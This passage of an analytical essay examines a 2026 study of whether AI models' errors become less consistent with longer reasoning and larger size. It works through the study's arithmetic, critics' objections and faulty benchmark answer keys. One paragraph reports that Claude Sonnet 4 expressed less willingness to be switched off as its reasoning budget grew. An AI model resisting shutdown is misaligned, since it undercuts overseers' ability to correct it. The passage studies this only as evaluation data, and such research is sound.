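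One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposed almost the same formula as an objection to the post. The commenter wrote that the usual arguments about AI risk still hold if they refer to the product of intelligence and coherence instead of to intelligence alone. Developers are in effect training for that product, the commenter argued, because an AI that is intelligent but incoherent will struggle to compete in the market. Another commenter, Lauro Langosco, also thought that Sohl-Dickstein should have compared coherence with how good an entity is at going out into the world and getting what it wants. The survey had instead told its raters to set effectiveness aside.

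The best-known reply came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who rewrote the post's argument from an amoeba's point of view. The amoeba reasons that humans are less coherent than amoebas and so are unlikely to threaten them. Humans routinely destroy amoebas by washing or pouring bleach down a drain, usually without noticing. Gwern added that the US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence in the survey but still passes laws that bind Sohl-Dickstein and most of his readers. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM considers Gwern's comment a sufficient refutation of the 2023 post.

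The amoeba example shows that a powerful agent can destroy weaker ones without being more coherent than they are, but it seems an incomplete refutation. Sohl-Dickstein did not say that incoherent AI would be harmless, and he expected it to cause accidents. Someone who bleaches a drain is also competently pursuing an ordinary goal, so the example suggests that human levels of coherence are enough to do great harm, not that coherence makes no difference. Gwern's point about the size of accidents is harder to answer. As agents become more powerful, their worst mistakes become more destructive, even if they become rarer. An accident involving an AI that ran a country's power grid could be a catastrophe whether or not the AI was pursuing a goal. Gwern argued that anyone reassured by incoherence would have to show that it grows fast enough to outweigh the growth in power, and that existing estimates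 of an agent's power do not already account for it.

The trend might also reverse at higher levels of intelligence, and no survey of existing animals, institutions and AI models could settle whether it would. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that sufficiently intelligent entities might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent, as people perhaps do when they form organizations with a mission. One commenter expected this to be easier for an AI than for a human, because engineered systems are easier to modify than evolved ones. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should treat it as a warning sign of the more frightening kind of misalignment.

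To get better evidence, Sohl-Dickstein also suggested asking raters to compare two entities at a time, such as an ostrich and an ant, instead of sorting a long list. Better still, researchers could replace opinions with measurements. For animals and organizations, they could estimate how much time, food or money goes to activities with no direct link to survival or the organization's mission. For machine learning models, they could use parameter count or training computation as a stand-in for intelligence, and measure coherence by checking how well performance holds up when they change the task slightly or retrain the model with a different random seed. The 2026 study resembles this last proposal, except that it reruns trained models instead of retraining them.

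## Longer reasoning and longer action sequences

The study's most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. The researchers looked for this pattern by comparing questions that led to long reasoning with questions that led to little, and by comparing longer and shorter runs of the same question. The second comparison is more informative because models tend to reason longest about the questions they find hardest.

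### Science questions sorted by reasoning length

On GPQA, Hägele and colleagues averaged the reasoning length of a model's 30 runs on each question. They sorted the questions by that average, divided them into equal groups and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model, more steeply for some than others. Models made more errors on the questions they reasoned about for longer, so bias and variance both grew, but variance grew faster. The Brier and KL versions of the measure gave the same result. The larger Qwen3 models were more accurate than the smaller ones, but their error-incoherence was nearly the same and rose at nearly the same rate.

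Forced guessing doesn't explain the rise in variance, at least for the commercial models. These models stated a probability for every option, so a model uncertain between two answers could have given the same even split every time, which would have counted as bias. Variance grew because the stated probabilities changed from run to run.

In the format that asks for a single letter, the models changed their answer at least once in 30 runs on a large portion of the GPQA questions. This makes them sound more inconsistent than they are, because a model that departs from its usual answer on only 5% of runs has a 79% chance of doing so at least once in 30.

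### Coding tasks scored test by test

On SWE-bench Verified, the study calculated error from the result of every unit test. Write y for the result of one test on one run, which is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails. Write m for the share of the 30 runs on which that test passes. For each task:

coverage error = average over runs and tests of (1 − y)²

bias² = average over tests of (1 − m)²

variance = average over runs and tests of (y − m)²

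Since y is always 0 or 1, the coverage error is the fraction of tests that fail. Suppose a task has ten tests. Eight check that existing features still work, and they always pass. The other two check the fix, and each passes on 12 of the 30 runs, so m is 0.4 for both. The coverage error is 0.12, the bias² is 0.072 and the variance is 0.048. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.4.

That figure equals the pass rate of the two tests that sometimes fail. For pass-or-fail results, error-incoherence is the average chance, across all failures, that another run would pass the failed test. Failures in tasks with many tests count for less in this average. If error-incoherence rose from 0.2 to 0.4, a second attempt would pass two in five of the failed tests instead of one in five.

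The commercial models' error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. It started highest in o4-mini but rose more slowly there, while it started lowest and rose fastest in o3-mini. The trends were similar when the researchers measured length in tokens instead of actions. But reasoning tokens are a poor measure of length for Sonnet 4 on this test, because the testing software let it reason only before its first action.

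The limit of 250 messages and one hour per task complicates these results a little. When a run reached the limit, the researchers scored it as though the model had changed nothing, so tests of existing features counted as passes and tests of the fix as failures. A model that had written a correct fix but was still checking it would get no credit for it. This rule would add to the variance if some runs on a task succeeded and others reached the limit, and to the bias if all of them reached it, so its effect on the trend depends on how often each happened.

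### Questions about AI risk

For the multiple-choice part of Model-Written Evals, the target is the answer labeled as aligned. Error-incoherence again rose with reasoning length, and the paper's main example is a set of questions about survival instinct. Results for other sets were sometimes noisier, and Hägele and colleagues omitted sets with no noticeable trend from their graphs. This weakens the claim that the pattern holds across all tasks, because those sets are evidence against it.

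The disconnection question comes from this collection and was chosen because Sonnet 4's answers to it are highly variable. The score for such answers depends heavily on the version of the measure. A model that splits its answers evenly between two options has an error-incoherence of 0.5 in the Brier version but 0.95 in the KL version, which the study used for these questions. A KL value close to 1 can therefore come from an even split, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model usually gives the aligned answer.

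For the open-ended replies, the study measured only the variance of the embeddings, which did not cover the reasoning before each reply. This time the researchers showed results for every set of questions, and with a few exceptions, variance rose with reasoning length. This is probably the weakest of the results on length, because a question that leads a model to reason at length may also invite a longer and more qualified reply, which can be worded in more ways than a flat yes.

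### Whether harder questions explain the pattern

Accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so sorting questions by reasoning length also sorts them by difficulty. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this confound and call the resulting pattern "perhaps unsurprising". Different models seem to find the same questions difficult, and people don't always recognize that difficulty. Models from different companies tended to reason longest about the same GPQA questions, but average reasoning lengths were similar across the three hardest difficulty categories in GPQA's human labels.

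Harder questions don't necessarily make errors less consistent, contrary to what the commenter who called the result trivial supposed. The table below gives an example in which a model answers each question with a single letter. Each row covers ten questions, and each question has one tempting wrong answer.

| Questions | How the mistakes are spread | Error rate | Error-incoherence (Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
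| Easy | Always misses one question, never the other nine | 10% | 0 |
| Easy | Misses every question on 10% of runs | 10% | 0.9 |
| Hard | Always misses four questions, never the other six | 40% | 0 |
| Hard | Misses every question on 40% of runs | 40% | 0.6 |

Hard questions here have four times the error rate of easy ones, but the ratio could rise from 0 to 0.6, fall from 0.9 to 0, or stay at 0.

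AI agents fail both consistently and inconsistently. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares how closely repeated runs by agents from 11 families of frontier models followed the sequence of tool uses typical of successful runs. Agents varied most on tasks they completed only some of the time. They varied less on tasks they always failed, and the paper interprets this as agents consistently taking a wrong path because they lacked the ability to find the right one. If an increase in difficulty made agents always fail many tasks they had sometimes completed, their errors would become more consistent.

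The rise on GPQA is therefore a real finding, though a slightly odd one. If each question has one tempting wrong answer, the Brier ratio for a group of questions cannot be higher than the model's average accuracy on them. If accuracy falls and the ratio still rises, the ratio for the easy questions must have been well below that limit, so much of the error on them must have come from a few that the model nearly always missed. This reasoning applies only roughly to the study, because GPQA has three wrong options per question and the main results use stated probabilities.

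Faulty answer keys could produce errors of this kind. Suppose that 100 easy questions include two with the wrong option marked as correct. A model answers those two correctly on every run, and errs on 1% of runs on each of the other 98. The two bad keys account for two-thirds of its measured error, and its Brier ratio is 0.33. Now suppose that 100 hard questions also include two with bad keys, which the model again answers correctly on every run, and that it errs on 40% of runs on each of the others. The ratio is 0.57, so errors appear to become less consistent as questions get harder. With correct keys, the ratio would have fallen from 0.99 to 0.60.

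These numbers are invented, and the study did not estimate how many of GPQA's answer keys are wrong. A model that quickly and confidently recalls a false fact would affect the ratio in the same way, but its consistent error would be real. In either case, the comparison across questions may reflect the few mistakes models make on easy questions as much as the effects of long reasoning.

### Longer and shorter runs of the same question

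To control for differences between questions, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each GPQA question at their median length, and the runs on each SWE-bench task at their median number of actions. They then calculated accuracy and error-incoherence separately for the longer and shorter runs. Every question appears in both halves, so neither half can have harder questions or more faulty answer keys.

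Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer runs on both tests, while average accuracy was similar. The authors show the size of the gap only in graphs. They describe error-incoherence as "substantially higher" in the paper and write that it "spikes dramatically" in their blog post. The split leaves about 15 runs in each half, which makes the estimates rougher. If the runs are independent, the calculation now understates the Brier variance by about one fifteenth instead of one thirtieth, but this affects both halves alike.

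Errors can become less consistent without becoming more frequent. For example, a model's first idea might be right on one question and wrong on another. In short runs, it always keeps its first idea, so it is right half the time and all of its error is consistent. In long runs, it reconsiders and ends up with either answer equally often on each question. It is still right half the time, because reconsidering corrects as many wrong answers as it spoils right ones, but its Brier ratio is now 0.5.

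In this example, the model's wavering both lengthens the run and makes its ending less predictable, so the extra length isn't what causes the inconsistency. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) provides some evidence that wavering and length go together. It finds that reasoning runs from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, tend to be longer when the model makes interim guesses before settling on its final answer. On GPQA's hardest questions, length increased steadily with the number of these guesses. However, the analysis combines runs on different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the relationship.

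Models may also differ in what makes their runs long. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) measures how much of a model's reasoning is redundant by comparing up to three correct attempts at each problem. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could solve a problem efficiently on one attempt and struggle at length with the same problem on another. Qwen3's reasoning length seemed to be more of a fixed habit. If so, wavering should explain less of the variation in Qwen3's length, yet Qwen3 also showed higher error-incoherence in its longer runs. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* leaves out failed attempts, where struggle might matter most.

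The way the runs are divided could also exaggerate the gap. A few runs are usually far longer than the rest. For example, half the runs on a question might take between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the other half between 3,000 and 12,000, a range nine times as wide. If a model's answers depend at all on how long it reasons, they will vary more in the longer half because the lengths vary more, even if runs are equally consistent at every length. Comparing narrower bands of length would reduce this problem, but 30 runs are too few for that. The 320 runs that the researchers collected from o4-mini on every GPQA question, for a different experiment, might be enough.

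### Whether the effect belongs to the questions

Another critic accepted the correlation but doubted that it revealed anything about models. The critic argued that, for many questions, short chains of reasoning can plausibly support fewer of the answer options than long ones can. Longer runs would then produce more varied answers because of how the questions are built, regardless of who or what was reasoning. Splitting the runs on each question at the median length cannot rule this out, because the difference exists within each question.

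This is a fair objection to treating the result as a fact about how language models work. It weakens the practical forecast less, since a user whose task requires long reasoning will get inconsistent failures either way. The objection also seems to overstate how independent the questions are of the reasoner. If a question has only one correct answer, every argument for another option contains a flaw, which a better reasoner would find. The number of options that a long argument can plausibly support therefore depends on the reasoner as well as the question.

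An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning the length of reasoning instead of waiting for it to vary. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) uses a suitable design for another purpose. It gives models the same question under five sets of instructions:

- answer directly in one line
- think briefly, in at most three steps
- think in about seven steps
- consider several angles, in roughly fifteen steps
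- think step by step with no limit on length

To address the hot mess question, this design would need at least 30 runs under each instruction and a token limit far above its current 2,048. If long runs are inconsistent only because wavering makes them long, telling a model to reason for longer should have little effect on error-incoherence. If length itself causes the inconsistency, error-incoherence should rise with the assigned length.

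Even if answers became less consistent with longer reasoning, the critic's explanation could still be right, so the experiment would also need two kinds of question. Some would be arguable questions, where a long argument could plausibly lead to several options. Others would have only one defensible route, such as lengthy sums whose every step a program can check. If longer reasoning made answers less consistent even on the sums, that would count against the critic. If consistency fell only on the arguable questions, and by about the same amount in very different models, that would count in the critic's favor.

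The researchers have already done something like the first half of this. When they raised the reasoning budgets on GPQA, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Length alone is therefore unlikely to produce the large gap between longer and shorter runs, though a budget may change how a model reasons as well as how much.

### Earlier work on overthinking

Some members of the team had already studied how longer reasoning can go wrong. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which more reasoning makes answers worse, an effect they called overthinking. In one task, a prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer to every question in this task is 2.

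They tested both assigned and natural reasoning lengths. For natural length, they collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and calculated the accuracy at each rank. The later study similarly divided runs at the median length. When questions included five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer, and Claude Opus 4's fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%.

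It is hard to see how a long argument could justify an answer other than 2, so these results are some evidence against the idea that the questions are the problem. But Gema and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether a model's wrong answers agreed with one another. They also designed their tasks to expose this weakness. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate when they reasoned longer, and on GPQA the later study found little difference in accuracy between longer and shorter runs.

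A second task was logic puzzles, in which the solver works out each person's job, house and so on from a list of clues. Accuracy again fell as natural reasoning length increased, and the decline was more consistent than when the researchers assigned the length. They read the shortest and longest reasoning to see why. In short reasoning, the model tended to work through the clues systematically, while in long reasoning it often tried every possible arrangement and kept returning to deductions it had already made. This fits the idea that wavering produces long runs, and the researchers wrote that models might approach even the same puzzle in very different ways.

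Longer reasoning can also make errors more consistent. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, it gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress. This shift appeared in its predictions for 500 students taken together, so it looks like a growing systematic mistake and not just more noise. Adding examples of students with their actual grades to the prompt largely corrected the mistake.

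Something similar may have happened with the questions about survival instinct. As Sonnet 4's reasoning budget increased, the share of its answers that expressed willingness to be switched off fell from 60% to 47%. If its answers to every two-option question had split in those proportions, the Brier variance would have risen only from 0.48 to 0.50, while the bias² would have grown from 0.32 to 0.56. Error-incoherence would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.47. The actual questions surely did not all split alike, but the example shows that longer reasoning could make a model's answers about its own survival worse on average without making them much less consistent. Among the models and sets of safety questions that Gema and colleagues tested, only Sonnet 4 on the survival questions showed a consistent decline. The share for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%.

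In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues explain the effects of longer reasoning mainly by variance. Whenever one of their three small open models was about to stop reasoning, they removed the marker that ends the reasoning, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. On a set of school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000 tokens.

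The researchers also measured entropy, which is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. Entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. They argued that the early gain in accuracy was an illusion, because wider guessing hits the right answer more often by chance until the spread is too wide to be useful.

They illustrated this with a simple formula. Imagine that answers lie along a line, and that an answer earns more reward the closer it is to the best point. Write d for the distance between the model's average answer and the best point, v for the variance of its answers, and s² for how widely the reward is spread around the best point. If the answers and the reward both follow bell curves:

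expected reward = 1/√(2π(s² + v)) × exp(−d²/(2(s² + v)))

Setting the slope of this formula to zero shows that the reward is highest when s² + v = d². Some variance therefore helps when the average answer is far from the best point, because a few answers will land close to it. When d² is no greater than s², the average is already close enough that any additional variance lowers the reward. In the terms of the hot mess study, variance can help a model overcome a consistent error. The formula fits mathematics problems only loosely, because an answer that is slightly wrong is still wrong.

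Ghosal and colleagues also found that variance grew with length, but they measured a different kind of variance. They sampled several final answers from the end of a single chain of thought, which shows how much doubt remains after that reasoning. Hägele and colleagues restarted each run from the question. Only their method would detect a model whose answer is settled by the end of each run but differs from one run to the next. Hägele and colleagues also point out that adding "Wait" may not reproduce what happens when a model reasons at length without being prompted to, though the experiment does change length directly, unlike dividing runs at the median.

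### Evidence from 2026

*Coherence Collapse* (2026), a later study of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, found another connection between length and failure. It classifies 914 failed runs in which the problem was the quality of the agent's edits. Coherence collapse, in which the agent reaches the right code but then loses its way, accounted for 63.7% of the longest quarter of these runs and 21.7% of the shortest quarter. The paper examines consistency within a run, which the hot mess study did not measure.

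Its breakdown of these failures suggests that a run's length is often a result of the failure. In the more common form, which made up 29.1% of the 914 failures, the agent thrashed in confusion. These runs tend to be long, and the paper concludes that the thrashing is probably what makes them long. In another 10.6%, the agent wrote a correct fix and then spoiled it with further changes, which was about equally common in short and long runs.

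*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' values slant their numerical estimates, comes closest to repeating the median split on a 2026 model. It divides runs into five groups by reasoning length. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates were less slanted in runs with longer reasoning on eight of nine questions. Most other models showed a similar but usually weaker pattern, and the Qwen models were the main exception. A slant is a consistent error, so at first sight this agrees with the finding that consistent error matters less in longer runs.

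But the study found that models reason for longer, and make more separate estimates, when their first estimate falls on the side of a threshold that goes against their values. *Value Leakage* therefore warns against concluding that longer reasoning helps prevent the slant. The same caution applies to the longer runs on GPQA, where a model's first idea may have determined both how long it reasoned and how predictable its answer was. *Value Leakage* measures the slant, not the share of error that comes from variance, so the results on length and error-incoherence remain direct evidence only about the models of 2025.

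## Larger models compared with smaller ones

The results on length come from comparing questions, or runs of one question, within a single model. To test the effect of model size, Hägele and colleagues gave the same 5,700 MMLU questions and the same GPQA questions to Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, all with reasoning switched on.

The researchers sorted the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, then divided them into five groups of equal size and used the same groups for every model. They used reasoning length as a proxy for difficulty, which seems reasonable here because Qwen3 models of different sizes tended to reason longest about the same questions and got fewer of those right. Within each group, they measured how quickly bias and variance fell as the models got larger.

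### Separate slopes for bias and variance

The errors of language models often follow a power law as the models grow, and the study fits one to each part of the error. Write N for the number of parameters:

bias² = B × N^(−b)

variance = V × N^(−v)

B and V are constants for a given group of questions. The exponents b and v are called slopes because a power law becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Halving the error takes four times as many parameters with a slope of 0.5, and sixteen times as many with a slope of 0.25.

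Dividing one formula by the other gives:

variance / bias² = (V/B) × N^(b − v)

If b is greater than v, this quantity and error-incoherence both grow with model size, even though bias and variance both shrink. The invented figures below compare two models, one 16 times the size of the other. Bias has a slope of 0.5 in both groups of questions, while variance has a slope of 0.75 on the easy questions and 0.25 on the hard ones.

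| Questions | Parameters | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 billion | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.50 |
| Easy | 32 billion | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Hard | 2 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 32 billion | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The larger model makes less of both kinds of error. On the hard questions, it makes half as much inconsistent error as the smaller model and a quarter as much consistent error, so inconsistent error makes up two-thirds of its total, compared with half for the smaller model.

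Hägele and colleagues write that performance improved fastest on the hardest questions, although variance fell most slowly there. The example helps reconcile these two findings, which might otherwise look contradictory. If the models in the table answer with single letters, their error rate drops from 40% to 15% on the hard questions, a gain of 25 percentage points, and from 4% to 0.75% on the easy ones, a gain of about 3 points. In proportion, however, the easy errors fell more than fivefold and the hard ones less than threefold. The paper's statement about performance presumably refers to percentage points.

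### Results for three families of models

Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate in every group of MMLU questions. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all the groups. Variance fell quickly on the easy questions but much more slowly on the hard ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest. The pattern on GPQA was similar. Hägele and colleagues describe the trend in the hardest group as noisy, which is unsurprising on GPQA because a fifth of the test is only about 90 questions.

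The researchers repeated the comparison with Gemma 3 and Llama 3. These are not reasoning models, so the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. On GPQA, both families tended to imitate the few-shot examples, which gave answers without reasoning. The researchers removed the examples for these models, so the differences between their GPQA runs came only from random sampling.

Accuracy again rose strongly with size. In the hardest group, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for both families on GPQA and for Gemma 3 on MMLU, but not for Llama 3 on MMLU. The Gemma 3 trend rests on only four models, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, so one unusual model could change the slope considerably. The rule that records unreadable answers as equal probabilities for all the options may also have changed the measured trend with size in both families, because their smallest models probably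 gave unreadable answers more often than their largest ones.

The Qwen3 models probably differed in training as well as size. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers put their flagship models through four stages of training after the initial one, two of them devoted to reasoning. They trained the lightweight models mainly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each token. This took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process. A model trained by distillation might vary more or less between runs than one that learned by trial and error, but it is hard to say which.

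Hägele and colleagues also found that accuracy rose more steeply with size among Qwen3's reasoning models than among versions without reasoning, and they suggest that reinforcement learning and size multiply each other's benefits. But the smaller reasoning models may have acquired much of their skill by distillation rather than reinforcement learning. The versions without reasoning also answered without generating any text, so the two groups differed in how they were tested as well as how they were trained.

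### Why the hardest questions may behave differently

In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter agreed that the result on task difficulty was unsurprising but thought it might be surprising if variance's share of the error grew with model size. This can happen for a fairly ordinary reason, which is that the larger model has partly learned something the smaller one has not learned at all. Suppose a small model gives the same wrong answer to a question on every run, while a larger one gives that answer half the time and the correct answer the other half. By the Brier measure, bias² drops from 2 to 0.5 and variance rises from 0 to 0.5. The total error halves, while error-incoherence rises from 0 to 0.5.

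When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, the Brier ratio equals the model's accuracy, so any improvement on that question raises the ratio. Across a group of questions, the ratio can still fall if the questions the model still misses are mostly ones it always misses. That is most likely on easy questions, where a large model already gets nearly everything else right. This simple account would predict both halves of the study's finding. It also fits earlier research, cited by Hägele and colleagues, in which variance grew with model size before declining, although that research measured variance between retrained models, not between repeated runs.

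If this account is right, the rise on the hardest questions may not continue. A question that is hard for a model with 32 billion parameters will be easy for a much better one, and error-incoherence might then start to fall on the hardest group of questions too. The authors expect people to give more powerful models longer and more complex tasks, so their forecast could hold even if the trend on a fixed set of questions doesn't continue. Whether it holds depends on whether tasks get harder faster than models improve, and a comparison of sizes on fixed tests can't show that.

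The way the researchers grouped the questions could also have produced some of the pattern. They grouped them by how long the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about each one. A model tends to reason longer when it is less certain of its answer, so the easiest group will contain questions on which this model happens to be especially consistent, and the hardest group will contain questions on which it happens to be especially inconsistent. Smaller models will share these tendencies only in part. The largest model would therefore look more consistent than the smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on hard ones, even if size had no effect on consistency.

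Reasoning lengths are correlated between Qwen3 models, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The problem is worth taking seriously because model size made almost no difference on GPQA when the researchers sorted the questions by each model's own reasoning length. Grouping the questions by the reasoning length of a model outside the comparison, such as o4-mini, would show how much of the size effect remains.

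### Reasoning length as a better predictor than size

Hägele and colleagues also compared the influence of size with that of reasoning length directly. They fitted a regression to the Qwen3 results, using the logarithms of all three quantities. In its simplest form, such a regression looks like this:

log(error-incoherence) = a + p × log(reasoning length) + s × log(model size)

On both MMLU and GPQA, reasoning length had a much stronger effect than model size. The larger models reasoned for about as long as the smaller ones, so the regression could separate the two effects fairly well.

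This supports presenting length as the study's most robust finding, but it is weaker evidence about size than it seems. If error-incoherence falls with size on easy questions and rises on hard ones, a regression with a single slope for size will average the two trends, which will partly cancel out. A small value of s could therefore mean that size has little effect, or that it has opposite effects on easy and hard questions. Adding an interaction term between size and length would distinguish these possibilities.

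In this regression, reasoning length is also a proxy for whatever makes a question hard, so the objection in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* applies here too. The effect may come from the questions themselves. The regression shows only that knowing which questions a model faces helps predict its error-incoherence more than knowing its size does.

### The dispute over the abstract

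The paper's abstract says that the effect of size depends on the experiment, but that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". It concludes that making models larger seems unlikely to eliminate incoherence. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM called this a selective account of the results. He read most of the experiments as showing that coherence stayed the same or improved with size, so he considered the abstract technically true but misleading.

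RobertM accepted a few exceptions, including the toy optimizer and Gemma 3 on both tests. He thought the upward slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise. He pointed out that even for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest group.

RobertM had first written that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment". A commenter, David Johnston, replied that this was false, and RobertM agreed that he had been sloppy and changed it. Some of Johnston's counterexamples compared commercial models of undisclosed size, such as Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size. His better point seems to be that it is odd to describe the endpoint of an obvious trend as an exception. One rising slope among five could easily be noise, but noise is a less convincing explanation if the slopes change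 steadily from the easiest group to the hardest in more than one family of models. The order of the groups also matters for the paper's argument, which is mainly about hard tasks.

Sohl-Dickstein, replying for the authors, said that the balance of the evidence was difficult to judge and depended on how much weight each experiment received. He pointed to a figure in the paper that summarizes three settings, and said that two show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence and only one is mixed. He concluded that the relationship is complex and that more intelligence does not reliably make errors on a fixed task more consistent.

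Two of the three settings agree with the abstract, but this is weak support for it. One is the 2023 survey, which collected people's opinions about a different kind of coherence. The other is the toy optimizer, whose largest version has about 5 million parameters. The third setting, Qwen3 on MMLU, has mixed results and is the only one that measures how language models of different sizes answer questions. In that setting, error-incoherence clearly falls with model size on easy questions, and the opposite trend on the hardest questions is noisy.

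Sohl-Dickstein's more modest conclusion holds up much better. If larger size reliably made errors more consistent, the ratio would also fall in the hardest groups, and it mostly does not. RobertM went too far when he wrote that the paper's evidence "actively contradicted" a similar statement in the original blog post. That statement was only that larger size does not reliably reduce incoherence on hard problems, which is roughly what the graphs show.

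The authors' wording has also varied. The paper describes larger and more intelligent systems as "sometimes" more incoherent in a heading, but "often" more incoherent in the caption of the summary figure. The heading is closer to the results for language models. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship "inconsistent", which is more accurate still. But when they revised the post, they cut the words "on hard problems" from the statement RobertM had criticized, which now says that larger size "doesn't reliably reduce error incoherence". This made it less accurate, because larger size did reduce incoherence fairly regularly on easy questions.

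### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the tests could account for some of that reduction. If the answer key for a question is wrong, a model that reliably gives the correct answer is marked wrong every time, and making the model larger will not change that. As larger models stop making real mistakes on easy questions, these false ones should make up more of the remaining error, so error-incoherence should fall. This is an inference, not a finding of the study, but there is published evidence that MMLU has enough faulty questions to make it plausible.

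Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, asked 14 experts to check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and found that more than 9% were faulty. Their better-known estimate of 6.49% is for the whole of MMLU, where some subjects have many more questions than others. The hot mess study also sampled the subjects equally, so the higher figure probably fits its sample better, which would mean that more than 500 of its questions were faulty.

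Virology was the worst subject, with experts finding faults in 57% of its questions. About a third of all virology questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scored 60% on the full set of virology questions but 91% on the sound ones, which implies that about nine in ten of its apparent mistakes were on faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, likewise concluded that label errors are pervasive in popular tests and can hide models' remaining failures.

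A small number of wrong answer keys could reverse the trend with model size. Suppose three of 100 easy questions have the wrong key, and a smaller and a larger model both answer those three correctly on every run. On each of the other 97 questions, the smaller model gives one particular wrong answer on 10% of runs, and the larger model does so on 1%. The table uses the Brier version of the measure.

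| Model | Error rate on the 97 sound questions | Share of measured error due to wrong keys | Measured error-incoherence | Error-incoherence with correct keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10% | 24% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Larger | 1% | 76% | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The larger model's errors look much more consistent than the smaller one's, although its real errors are slightly less consistent. The KL version of the ratio falls similarly, from 0.76 to 0.24. Three wrong answer keys would make much less difference on hard questions. If the smaller model erred on 60% of runs on each correctly keyed question and the larger one on 40%, the Brier ratio would rise from 0.38 for the smaller model to 0.56 for the larger. If all the keys were correct, it would rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

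Wrong answer keys may be especially common in the easy groups. Gema and colleagues note that many of the wrong keys in virology are for relatively simple questions, such as identifying the description of a pandemic. A model would presumably answer such a question quickly, so the study's sorting method would put it in an easy group.

Other MMLU questions are faulty because they are too unclear to answer, or have two correct options or none. A model of any size might reason about these at length and give different answers on different runs. Such questions would tend to fall into the harder groups and keep variance from dropping there. Faulty questions could therefore exaggerate both the fall in error-incoherence on easy questions and the rise on hard ones.

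There are reasons to doubt that wrong answer keys explain the whole pattern. In the example above, bias² falls by about half on the hard questions between the smaller and the larger model, but by only about a quarter on the easy ones, because nearly all of the bias² there comes from wrong keys. The study found that bias fell at similar rates in every group, which would be surprising if wrong keys caused most of the bias on easy questions. Models may also have memorized some wrong keys. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that models matched the official answers to faulty questions at least as often as those to sound ones, which they saw as possible evidence that the questions had been in the training data. The study would count a memorized wrong answer as correct.

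Models also make real, consistent mistakes on easy questions. When Vendrow and colleagues revised 15 popular tests to remove errors and ambiguities, they found that frontier models still failed some simple tasks, including elementary mathematics word problems, and consistently struggled with certain kinds of problem. Correcting the answer keys would raise the measured error-incoherence on easy questions, but because of these real mistakes, probably not all the way to the values in the last column of the table.

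Faulty questions could weaken both sides' arguments in the dispute over the abstract. RobertM relies largely on the easier groups, where wrong answer keys would make larger models look more consistent than they are. The authors rely on the hardest group, where unclear questions would make larger models look less consistent than they are. Because the study's data and the experts' corrections are both public, other researchers could remove the faulty questions that appear in both samples and refit the slopes without rerunning the models.

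## Small models trained to imitate an optimizer

In one experiment relevant to the dispute over model size, Hägele and colleagues trained very small transformers (the kind of network behind large language models) to imitate an optimizer instead of answering questions. An optimizer is a system whose steps reliably move it towards the best value of a fixed objective. They wanted to know which improves faster as models grow, their knowledge of the right target or their ability to move towards a target reliably. If a model learns the target first, its remaining errors should scatter around the right place, whereas if it learns reliability first, its runs should end together in a wrong place.

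AI safety researchers use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer. Hägele and colleagues describe their experiment as essentially an attempt to train one on purpose.

### The function and the teacher

The task is to find the lowest point of a function of four numbers:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is the current position, a list of four coordinates, and b is the position of the minimum, where f is 0. The matrix A sets how sharply f curves upwards in each direction. With only two coordinates, the graph of f would be a smooth bowl, usually longer in one direction than the other.

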